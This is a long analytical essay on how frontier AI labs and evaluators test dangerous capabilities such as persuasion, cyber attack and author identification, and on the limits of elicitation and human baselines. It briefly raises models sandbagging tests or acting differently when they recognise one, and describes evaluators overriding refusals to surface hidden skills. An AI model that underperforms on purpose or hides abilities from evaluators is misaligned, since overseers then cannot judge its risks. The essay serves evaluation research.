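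Requiring a good test also works poorly for isolated skills in general, because a new or unusual skill probably doesn't have one yet, and a company has less reason to build a test for a skill it doesn't track. OpenAI has "research categories" for capabilities that don't meet its criteria, and promises to develop threat models and tests for them, but it left persuasion out of these too. Anthropic had made a similar judgment in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, which acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but made no commitments about it because the capability was not well enough understood.

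OpenAI's tracked and research categories cover, at least in part, seven of the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed. The two missing are persuasion and political strategy. Some manipulation is still covered, because the research category for long-range autonomy includes social engineering, which means tricking people into helping an attack, such as by talking an employee into revealing a password. None of the categories would cover a model that talked a million voters out of voting.

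### The return of harmful manipulation

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 put harmful manipulation back on a list of risks, next to cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements, including those of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which names the same four risks. The framework also sets a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

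For each of the other three risks, OpenAI defines three tiers of capability and estimates the severity and probability of harm. It does neither for harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it.

A company that monitors how its model is used may notice an influence operation, since these usually involve many accounts and repeated messages. Testing how well the model argues in one conversation gives little evidence of whether anyone is running such a campaign. But monitoring can't inform the decision to release a model, and it doesn't work for models that people run on their own computers. It also doesn't show whether the messages changed readers' minds, so it could catch a clumsy campaign and miss an unusually persuasive one.

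In September, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing additional harm on a severe scale. The threshold gives evaluators a reason to run experiments on manipulation, but it describes an outcome and sets no score, so they have to judge how the results relate to it.

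| Document | Date | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Tracked | Four |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | October 2024 | Acknowledged, without commitments | None |
| OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework | April 2025 | Neither tracked nor a research category | None |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | One of four named risks | Left to developers |
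| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | Tracked | One threshold |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Named risk, with an exploratory approach | None |

OpenAI seems to have put manipulation back on its list more because of the law than because of the 2026 experiments, since it published the new framework a month before Hackenburg and colleagues released their paper. The legal pressure is fairly weak, though. As the European Parliament explains, the Commission presents the Code as a practical way to comply, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Only harmonised standards can do that, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

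All these lists depend on people thinking of a threat in advance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that this will become harder because AI models learn from different data than people do and may develop different abilities. Their example is a language model that also trains on genetic data and spots biological threats that human experts miss. OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2023, calling its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promising a continual search for unknown risks. Such a search can add a category once somebody sees signs of a new skill, but it needs a way to detect those signs.

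### Cheap tests before expensive ones

Thorough tests can take months, so OpenAI starts with quicker ones. Every model covered by its Preparedness Framework goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests that measure rough proxies for a dangerous capability. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest a model may have reached a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the results. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by human experts to bring out the capability. If all the scores are low, the group may recommend no further action.

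OpenAI introduced this arrangement because it now releases improved models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. The arrangement works well if the cheap test and the dangerous skill rise together. Suppose that evaluators run the expensive test only on models that score at least one standard deviation above average on the cheap one, and that a model's dangerous skill is two standard deviations above average. Using the same simple model as for the correlation between skills:

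cheap score = r × 2 + √(1 − r²) × noise

The model has about a 97% chance of going on to the expensive test if the correlation between the cheap test and the skill is 0.9, but only a 50% chance if the correlation is 0.5. A skill that is isolated from a model's other abilities is likely to correlate weakly with any test that doesn't measure it directly. Biological design models are an extreme case, because one that can't read a question would fail a written biology exam even if it designed good molecules.

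Cheap, narrow tests can also rank models differently from expensive cyber ranges, as the AI Security Institute found with open-weight models. Its narrow tests are self-contained tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the narrow tests, but on a range called The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model than Opus 4.5. The Institute treats the range results as less certain because it has only a few ranges. Here the narrow tests made DeepSeek V4-Pro look more dangerous than the range did, which wastes some effort but doesn't hide a skill. For a model that was unusually good at long attacks, narrow tests could instead make it look less dangerous than a range would.

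### The assumption that warning signs come first

Safety frameworks also rely on inexpensive or easy tests to predict what later models will do. The idea is that before a model can do something dangerous, an earlier model will do something similar but easier, which gives the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart call these easier abilities precursor capabilities. They found that early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks discussed this safety margin explicitly, while OpenAI's relied on it implicitly.

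According to Barnett and Thiergart, precursor capabilities can warn of a dangerous capability only if the precursors exist, evaluators can measure them, and evaluators detect them before the dangerous capability arrives. They describe two ways this could fail. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability might be so small that a model crosses it between rounds of testing. Or both might appear together, for example because the same improvement in training caused them, and evaluators would have no warning.

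Missing a warning matters less if evaluators test every model thoroughly before release. Barnett and Thiergart accept that sufficiently thorough tests could detect even a sudden capability in time to prevent misuse by the public, as long as nobody had stolen the model. The assumption that a warning will come first matters more when developers use it to justify skipping thorough tests, or when a model could do harm inside the company before release.

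### What happened in cyber testing

The AI Security Institute's cyber results from April to December 2026 are a good test of this assumption. The institute has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023, using progressively harder tasks. One of its test ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, covers industrial control systems, and the third, Zero Energy, is a more secure company network.

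| Model | When the institute published the result | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | None | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | – | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | – | – | 12 of 12 |

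*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range with a security firm. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weakness for models to find. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The typical successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

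The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) counts only completed runs, and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The results show a very large difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, but they therefore don't show that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company.

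"Never" and "always" are also slightly too strong for samples this small. Ten failures in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as about 26%, and eleven successes in eleven attempts with a rate as low as 76%.

There had been many signs that something like this would happen. In April, the AI Security Institute announced plans for better-defended ranges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, because undefended ranges would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. By May, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed all six of the longest narrow tasks every time. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had estimated that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were already well ahead of that trend. In August, before releasing GPT-6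 Astra, OpenAI announced that early tests could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

Precursors did come first, roughly as the frameworks assume, but evaluators misjudged how quickly the harder capability would follow. This resembles Barnett and Thiergart's case of a gap smaller than expected, since OpenAI's next model crossed it. Anyone who tested only at each new release would have seen no intermediate result on Zero Energy.

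Other tests show a more gradual improvement between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 17% to 39% on hard problems involving real software and hardware, and from 14% to 63% on easy ones. Neither model solved any of the most difficult problems.

The way evaluators score a long attack may explain part of the contrast. If an attack has n steps, every step is essential, and a model completes each with probability p, then:

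chance of completing the attack = pⁿ

A model that is 90% reliable at each step of a 32-step attack completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 99% reliability per step, it succeeds 72% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time. This calculation is only rough, since real models can retry a failed step and may fail because they lack one essential ability. But it shows how steady improvement in each step can look like a sudden jump when evaluators count only complete attacks.

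Counting the steps a model completes gives an earlier warning than counting only finished attacks. Before Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 of the 32 steps on average but had never finished the attack.

Cybersecurity is also one of the best cases for the assumption, because evaluators had already identified the threat and built a series of increasingly difficult tests for it. A general score would not have been enough, since the combined index OpenAI reported hardly changed between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A similar series for persuasion would be harder to maintain, because each new test requires conversations with hundreds of people. The institute can reuse a simulated network to test another model without recruiting anyone.

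## Skills that do not show under ordinary prompting

A test can cover the right model and the right skill and still give a score that is far too low. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes a test in which o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, had to order DNA from a supplier's website. In one of OpenAI's set-ups, a version without safety training never succeeded. When OpenAI gave it browsing software from a testing company called Ranger, it succeeded 92% of the time.

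OpenAI describes its test results as probable lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. A success shows that a model has an ability, as long as the model wasn't lucky and hadn't seen the answer in training. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found a way to bring it out.

Evaluators are also at a disadvantage because users far outnumber them. Suppose that one prompt in 100 brings out a hidden skill, and evaluators try 50 prompts at random. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If 1,000 users then try one prompt each, the chance that they all fail is about 1 in 23,000. To argue that a model lacks a skill, evaluators therefore need advantages that users don't have, such as a version of the model that never refuses or the ability to train it further.

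### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for a hidden skill. In a 2025 study of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. A plain prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, had a persuasive effect of 8.34 points. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.60 points, an increase of 27%. The next-best prompt beat the plain one by only about 1.4 points.

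Some prompts based on psychological theory did worse than the plain prompt, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (listening without judging and exchanging personal stories). An evaluator who chose a prompt from the research literature could easily have underestimated how persuasive the models were.

The choice of prompt also affects comparisons between models. The information prompt helped GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped the August 2024 version, so a test with only a plain prompt would have made the models look more alike. With the information prompt, the March version made over 25 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Its claims were accurate 62% of the time with the information prompt and 78% of the time with a different prompt.

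Personalisation added only about 0.4 points on average, and the method made little difference. The researchers tried adding each person's initial opinion and reasons to the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations labelled with personal details, and giving those details to the reward model. None of these added more than one point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that the best combination of model, prompt, personalisation and training would achieve 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination they tested. This isn't an upper limit, because the study covered only eight prompts and a few training methods. New prompts are easy to write but expensive to test on people.

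Tools can reveal skills that a model can't use through text alone, as Ranger's software did for o3-mini, but they can also lower its performance. On another task, finding a virus's published genome in a public archive, OpenAI's o1 succeeded 83% of the time without Ranger's software and 17% of the time with it. Evaluators therefore have to build and compare several set-ups, which takes engineering time.

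Repeated attempts can reveal skills that a model has but uses unreliably. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. For example, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but the score rose to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts (Stein-Perlman, 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*).

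Counting the best attempt makes sense when a user can recognise success, such as when a program passes its tests. A persuader usually gets only one conversation with each person, so something has to choose the best reply before the person sees it. The reward model selected the replies for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeated attempts mainly use computing power, and the amount grows with the number of attempts.

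### Further training and refusals

Fine-tuning can bring out skills that ordinary prompting misses. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asking which post a man was more likely to have written.

The researchers wanted to train the model without telling it any correct answers. Their algorithm starts with a few randomly labelled examples and then asks the model to label others one at a time, revising earlier labels where necessary. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

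score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability is high when the model can easily guess each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. The algorithm finds a contradiction if, for example, one label marks post A as more likely than post B to have been written by a man and another marks B as more likely than A. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it produced.

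With this training, the model was right about 80% of the time, the same as after training on the correct answers. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on 100 test pairs. Neither a commercial chat model nor a model prompted with the annotators' labels showed the full skill. The annotators had labeled only 53.8% of the prompt's examples correctly, barely better than chance, so the model had little to learn from. Superhuman skills are generally difficult to bring out this way, because human examples may teach a model to perform at a human level.

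The 80% result is superhuman only relative to five annotators, and specialists in writing style might do better. The method also works only for concepts the model already has. When Wen and colleagues secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, the model did no better than chance at guessing which poem they liked.

That limit is useful to an evaluator because the method then brings out a skill instead of teaching one, whereas training on many correct answers could give a model an ability it didn't have before. The distinction matters less for open-weight models, since anyone who downloads one can train it further. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) notes that prompting may not reveal the worst that such models could do, and that a model still failing after reinforcement learning would be stronger evidence of safety.

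Fine-tuning takes computing power, skilled staff and access to the model's weights, and it doesn't always work. Training on successful conversations, for example, brought no clear gain in persuasiveness.

Evaluators also need to remove refusals. With safety training, o3-mini never completed the DNA order, even with Ranger's software. In another OpenAI test, a model plays a con artist who tries to get money from a second model. The version of o3-mini without safety training received a payment in 79% of conversations, and safety training lowered the number of payments and the total amount. But a version that never refuses is more dangerous if someone steals it, and outside evaluators can use it only if the developer gives them access.

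A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, even during training meant to bring out its skills. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### Two tests based on a Reddit forum

Linch argues that persuasion experiments draw out too little of what models can do, citing two tests of GPT-4o. The model reached about the 78th percentile of human persuaders in a test by OpenAI and a reported 98th in a covert experiment by University of Zurich researchers. Both tests used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with about four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view.

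OpenAI ran its test offline, using old posts and persuasive human replies. Models wrote replies to the same posts, and human evaluators rated the replies from 1 to 5. The test used 3,000 of these ratings. OpenAI's percentile is the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply has a higher rating than a randomly chosen human one. The o3-mini system card places GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini between the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI said that clearly superhuman performance would be well above the 95th.

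The Zurich researchers posted AI-written replies on the forum itself from November 2024 to March 2025. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), shows that the 98th percentile does not belong to GPT-4o alone. For each post, their system wrote 16 candidate replies, and an AI judge picked a winner through a knockout tournament. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system:

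| Version | Who wrote the candidates | Replies that earned a delta | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 17% | 98th | 96th |
| Personalised | The same three models, given the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 99th | 98th |
| Community-aligned | GPT-4o fine-tuned on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 88th | 75th |

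Human replies earned a delta about 3% of the time. The experts were users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The one version that used GPT-4o alone did about half as well as the others, which may be due to the fine-tuning, the lack of other models or both. Personalisation again made little difference.

The two tests also define percentiles differently. OpenAI compared single AI replies with single human replies, whereas the Zurich researchers compared their system's average success rate with each user's. Suppose one person's replies vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, while people's averages vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. A system 0.41 above the human average would then outrank 98% of people, but one of its replies would beat a random human reply only 61% of the time. On the same assumptions, a system that won 78% of such comparisons would outrank practically everyone.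 The higher Zurich percentile is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's test missed something.

Both studies have other limitations. OpenAI's evaluators rated arguments about other people's opinions, whereas a delta comes from the person whose view is being challenged. The Zurich researchers kept only 478 of their 1,061 posts because the rest were later deleted. They also compared their system with people who had chosen which posts to answer, which is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

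The live experiment also seriously breached research ethics. The researchers did not ask for consent, and they broke the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. Their accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but described the risks as minimal. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit issued legal demands. The researchers abandoned the study.

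Linch agrees that the experiment was unethical but thinks this made it more realistic, since people who use AI to manipulate others will also lie. This is a fair point, because ordinary tests leave out such lying. But the draft doesn't report results separately for replies that used a false identity, so it cannot show how much the lies helped. Responsible evaluators can't repeat such a test, so they will probably keep underestimating what a dishonest user could achieve.

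### Recognising who wrote a text

None of the companies' lists of dangerous capabilities includes identifying who wrote an anonymous text, although this could expose a whistleblower. Early reports of the skill came from people using base models, which have had no post-training, who found that the models named them from their writing.

The pseudonymous researcher janus tested how well a base version of GPT-4 could identify an author from their writing. Janus gave the model a forum comment followed by the words "comment by" and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. For a comment by gwern, a prolific pseudonymous writer, the model assigned the correct name a probability of about 92%. A weaker base model assigned it about 1%.

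The GPT-4 base model gave Beth Barnes's name a probability of about 6% as the author of a comment she had written, and it ranked other names higher. An evaluator who looked only at the model's best guess would have recorded a failure. But 6% was about 1,100 times the probability it gave her name for gwern's comment, so the model had detected strong evidence that she wrote hers.

*Truesight*, a forum post named after the skill's nickname, explains why language models develop the skill. They learn to predict the next word, and knowing who is writing helps with that. During chat training, they may then learn that it is rude to guess personal details about a stranger. The post recommends making the model choose between fixed options or reading its probabilities, as janus did.

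Others on these forums argued that evaluators would miss such skills because they mostly give fixed tasks to chat models. Base models showed the skill when they could continue a text freely, so these writers wanted more open-ended exploration. They have a good case, though chat training seems to hide the skill more than remove it.

By 2026, chat models were naming authors too. In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper describes giving 125 words from an unpublished draft to Claude Opus 4.7, which named her as the most likely author. ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Claude also recognised a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, but only after she strengthened the prompt to overcome its reluctance to identify a student. It failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names, although it sometimes named other people in their social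 circle.

One of Piper's readers suggested that Claude might name her because she is known for running such tests. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) gives some evidence against this, because the model also reliably identified Stevens, who is much less well known. When Stevens asked directly, Claude replied that it knew nothing about the person it was talking to, so an evaluator who relied on that answer would have missed the skill.

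Controlled studies support these reports. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that leading models could name many authors from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates, and that Claude Opus 5.5 did best.

It is less clear that the skill is superhuman. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) asked models to pick a scientific paper's author from five candidates in the same field, given its title and abstract. The best model chose correctly 42% of the time, while 20 graduate researchers, who judged five papers each, managed only 11%. Random guessing would score 20%, so the researchers were a very weak human baseline. The model beat them by 31 percentage points but beat chance by only 22.

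Gloire and Mitra also found that more elaborate elicitation can give worse results. They shortlisted the authors a model considered most likely, adding names until the combined probability reached 50%. The shortlist included the true author about 61% of the time. This fell to about 54% when one model revised another's answers over several rounds, even though the shortlists were longer.

Web access makes identification possible even when the model doesn't recognise the style. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, after removing the links and other direct identifiers. An AI agent that could search the web correctly identified 67% of them, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each search cost $1 to $4. People who had been open about their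 identity are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Lermen and colleagues say that a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, so the agent mainly lowers the cost.

Locating photographs is a similar case. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 was far more accurate than non-experts at working out where privacy-sensitive photographs had been taken. Expert players of location-guessing games would be a more demanding comparison.

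### Whether companies elicit enough

Stein-Perlman argues that AI companies underestimate their models' capabilities because they do too little to elicit them, and that they publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. That is 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the 0.03 difference Anthropic reported between the two models.

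In another case, other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman thinks the model did lack dangerous cyber skills, as Meta concluded, but that Meta's tests had not shown this. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, and they come from 2025 or earlier, so they are better evidence that large errors happen than of how common such errors are now.

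The companies don't seem to have answered this criticism directly. Anthropic had already said that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, possibly for a good reason, and wants the company to explain the difference. OpenAI calls its results lower bounds, which concedes the general point, but it doesn't estimate how much higher the true abilities might be.

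One of Stein-Perlman's readers argued that the problem was less serious than it looked. Current tests don't require a model to remember things for long or keep learning, so high scores already exaggerate how useful it is in practice. This may be true of long projects such as developing a weapon. The argument is less reassuring about tasks that don't require long memory or continued learning, such as persuading someone in ten minutes or naming the author of a paragraph.

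## Scoring a skill above the human level

Chess programs kept improving after they could beat every human player, and their ratings show by how much. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim points out that testers can measure this improvement only because the programs play one another. In 1970, a tester could have asked grandmasters to grade a program's moves. This would have worked for decades but failed by the late 1990s, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the ones that win. A grandmaster who lost to two programs might not be able to tell which was slightly better than people and which was far better.

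Most dangerous skills have no such contest, and some have no answer key either. Manheim worries that a model could far surpass the best humans at one of these skills without anyone being able to tell.

### How chess ratings pass the human level

Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict how many points one player will take from another. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point:

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) / 400))

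A player rated 1,600 who meets someone rated 1,400 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 0.76. Over ten games that comes to 7.6 points. If the player takes 9 points, the rating was probably too low, and it goes up:

change in rating = K × (actual score − expected score)

K controls how quickly ratings move. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), sets it at 20 for most established players below 2,400, so this player gains 20 × 1.4 = 28 points.

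Now imagine a human champion rated 2,800 and four programs, each of which takes 76 points in 100 games from the next player down.

| Program | Rating | Points in 100 games against the champion | Points in 100 games against the next player down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 76 | 76 |
| B | 3,200 | 91 | 76 |
| C | 3,400 | 97 | 76 |
| D | 3,600 | 99 | 76 |

Games against the champion hardly distinguish C from D, since a difference of two points in 100 games could easily be luck. Games between the two programs show which is stronger. FIDE's rules call the rating gap implied by a perfect score "necessarily indeterminate" and use 800 as a placeholder. A program that wins every game against people therefore needs to play stronger opponents before anyone can rate it.

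Real chess programs are well into this range. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* puts the best human's rating at 2,837 and the best programs' ratings at about 3,700. According to the formula, the human would score less than one point in 100 games.

An Elo rating compares a player only with others rated in the same group. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) lists the program Stockfish 18 at 4,093 for one chess variant and 3,829 for another. Each list has its own opponents and starting point, so the difference doesn't show that Stockfish plays the second variant worse. A single rating can also hide a weakness. According to a comment under *Superhuman isn't well specified*, the best Go programs reliably fall for odd tricks that wouldn't fool a person.

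### Four ways to score a skill

| Basis of the score | Examples | What limits the score |
|---|---|---|
| A contest | Chess, negotiation over a fixed sum | The strongest available opponent |
| An outcome somebody can check | Author identification, breaking into a test network | Full marks |
| A measured effect on people | Persuasion | The ends of the scale and people's willingness to change |
| Expert opinion alone | Strategic advice | The experts' own judgement |

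A test with an answer key can be scored much like a chess tournament, with each question treated as an opponent. Jo and Wilson describe item response theory, a method from human testing that estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty together. In the method's simplest form, the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty, through the same kind of curve as the Elo formula. A model that answers every question correctly, like a player who wins every game, can't be rated precisely, so evaluators have to find harder questions.

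Author identification suits this method because the true author is usually on record. Evaluators can make the task harder by shortening the texts or adding candidates, but people's scores will fall to chance before models' scores do. The graduate researchers who had to pick a paper's author from five names did no better than guessing. Harder versions of that test would still rank models, but they couldn't measure how far the models were above people.

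Negotiation is a contest when two sides divide a fixed sum. Two brilliant negotiators may split the money evenly, just as two beginners might, so a result is weak evidence of skill unless we know who the opponent was. Most real negotiations can also leave both sides better off, which a score for winning doesn't measure. Ratings from games between machines may not apply to negotiations with people, for the same reason that Cicero could not rely on self-play alone.

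Persuasion could also be scored as a contest, with two persuaders arguing opposite sides to the same listener and then swapping sides with a new listener. Experiments have mostly measured each persuader's effect separately, which is simpler and allows a control group.

Strategic advice is the hardest of these skills to score. If a political party asks how to win a close election, the election will happen only once, luck will play a large part in the result, and nobody will see what different advice would have achieved. Evaluators may therefore ask experts whether the advice is good, but the experts could be wrong. In Manheim's medical example, a system might recommend a treatment that works better than the usual one, and doctors would mark the system down because they consider the treatment a mistake.

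Suppose an answer key is written by experts who answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. A perfect model will agree with the key on 80% of the questions, while a model that copies the experts' mistakes will agree on all of them. Two experts whose mistakes are independent agree with each other only 68% of the time, so an evaluator who knew this could still see that the perfect model was unusually good. But experts with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. If they agreed with each other 90% of the time, the perfect model would look worse than a human.

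Evaluators can sometimes score a skill by outcomes instead of expert opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) does this for research judgement, the ability to choose informative experiments. Human experts compete with AI systems at planning the work, and both have the same AI coder, computing power and time. Evaluators might be able to score strategic advice in a similar way if they broke it down into many small predictions that soon turn out right or wrong.

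Manheim's problem is also less severe for dangerous skills than for skills in general. A skill is dangerous because it changes something in the world, such as who controls a computer or what people believe, and those changes are often measurable. The more common difficulty is finding a good harmless substitute to measure.

### The ends of a scale

Persuasion scores have an upper limit, unlike chess ratings. On the 0-to-100 attitude scale used in the contest with experts, someone who starts at 30 can move up by at most 70 points, and someone who starts at 85 by at most 15, however good the persuader is.

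The AI's lead over people was larger among listeners who agreed less at the start. Hackenburg and colleagues put it at 8.7 points for listeners at the 25th percentile of starting agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. They suggest that part of the difference may arise because people who already agreed had less room to change.

A simple model shows that lack of room could account for all of it. Assume that each persuader closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the listener's starting rating and 100:

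shift = f × (100 − starting rating)

If the two percentiles were at ratings of 30 and 70, and the AI's f were 0.124 higher than the humans', the AI would lead by 0.124 × 70 = 8.7 points at the lower rating and 0.124 × 30 = 3.7 points at the higher one. The difference between these leads would come entirely from the scale, because the AI would be equally superior with both groups.

Other evidence suggests that the scale is not the whole explanation. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) found larger effects among people who initially disagreed with the AI in two of its three kinds of spoken conversation. The results changed little when the researchers left out people with extreme opinions or used a statistical method designed for scales with fixed ends. People who disagree may have heard fewer of the arguments before.

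The ceiling probably made the AI's lead look smaller than it was, because it limits the stronger persuader's measured effect more. The lead was still visible, since an average effect of about 13 points is far from the top of the scale. The ceiling would matter much more for a future model that brought nearly every listener close to 100. Manheim describes a similar problem with self-driving cars, which obey the speed limit, so their driving never shows whether they would be safer than people at higher speeds.

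Counting the listeners who changed sides gives a different result for the same conversations. Among listeners who began opposed to the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. This measure is also incomplete, because it ignores listeners who moved a long way without crossing the midpoint.

The size of the AI's lead also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the listeners again months later, the AI's remaining effect was 1.9 points and the humans' was 0.4. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points, from 5.6 for the same listeners immediately after the conversations. The ratio of the two effects had grown from less than two to nearly five, but it means very little because the human effect was so close to zero.

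### Which humans to compare with

An early claim put OpenAI's GPT-4 in the 90th percentile on the bar exam. The newsletter One Useful Thing describes a re-analysis that placed it in the 69th percentile of everyone who took the exam and the 48th percentile, about average, of those who passed. The same answers could produce all three percentiles, because a percentile depends on who the model is compared with.

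*Superhuman isn't well specified* gives the example of CheXNet, a 2017 system for detecting pneumonia on X-rays, which did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Since few people are radiologists, it was therefore better than more than 99% of people, but not better than the best human tested.

How good "the best human tested" is depends on how many people the evaluators test. If experts' skill follows a bell curve, the best of two experts is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the expert mean, the best of ten is 1.54 above, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. A model two standard deviations above the mean would usually beat the best of ten experts and lose to the best of 100. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline, with at least two attempts per task. That is stricter than using the average, but an expert who wasn't recruited could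 easily do better.

People also need time, tools and a reason to try in order to do their best. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state how much time and what resources human participants had. It warns that poor elicitation of the human group can lower the baseline and make a model look more dangerous than it is. The usual problem is that poor elicitation of the model makes it look less dangerous than it is.

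Whether a skill counts as superhuman can depend on which tools the humans are allowed to use. A chess player with a program on their phone can match the program. *TasteVal* gave its experts an AI coder but did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, which keeps the comparison focused on judgement. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over coached debaters was about half its lead over random laypeople, and it might have been smaller still over people with AI help during the conversation.

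Whether a model outperforms people can also depend on whether the comparison accounts for cost. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, where online workers averaged about 64%. But it attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5.

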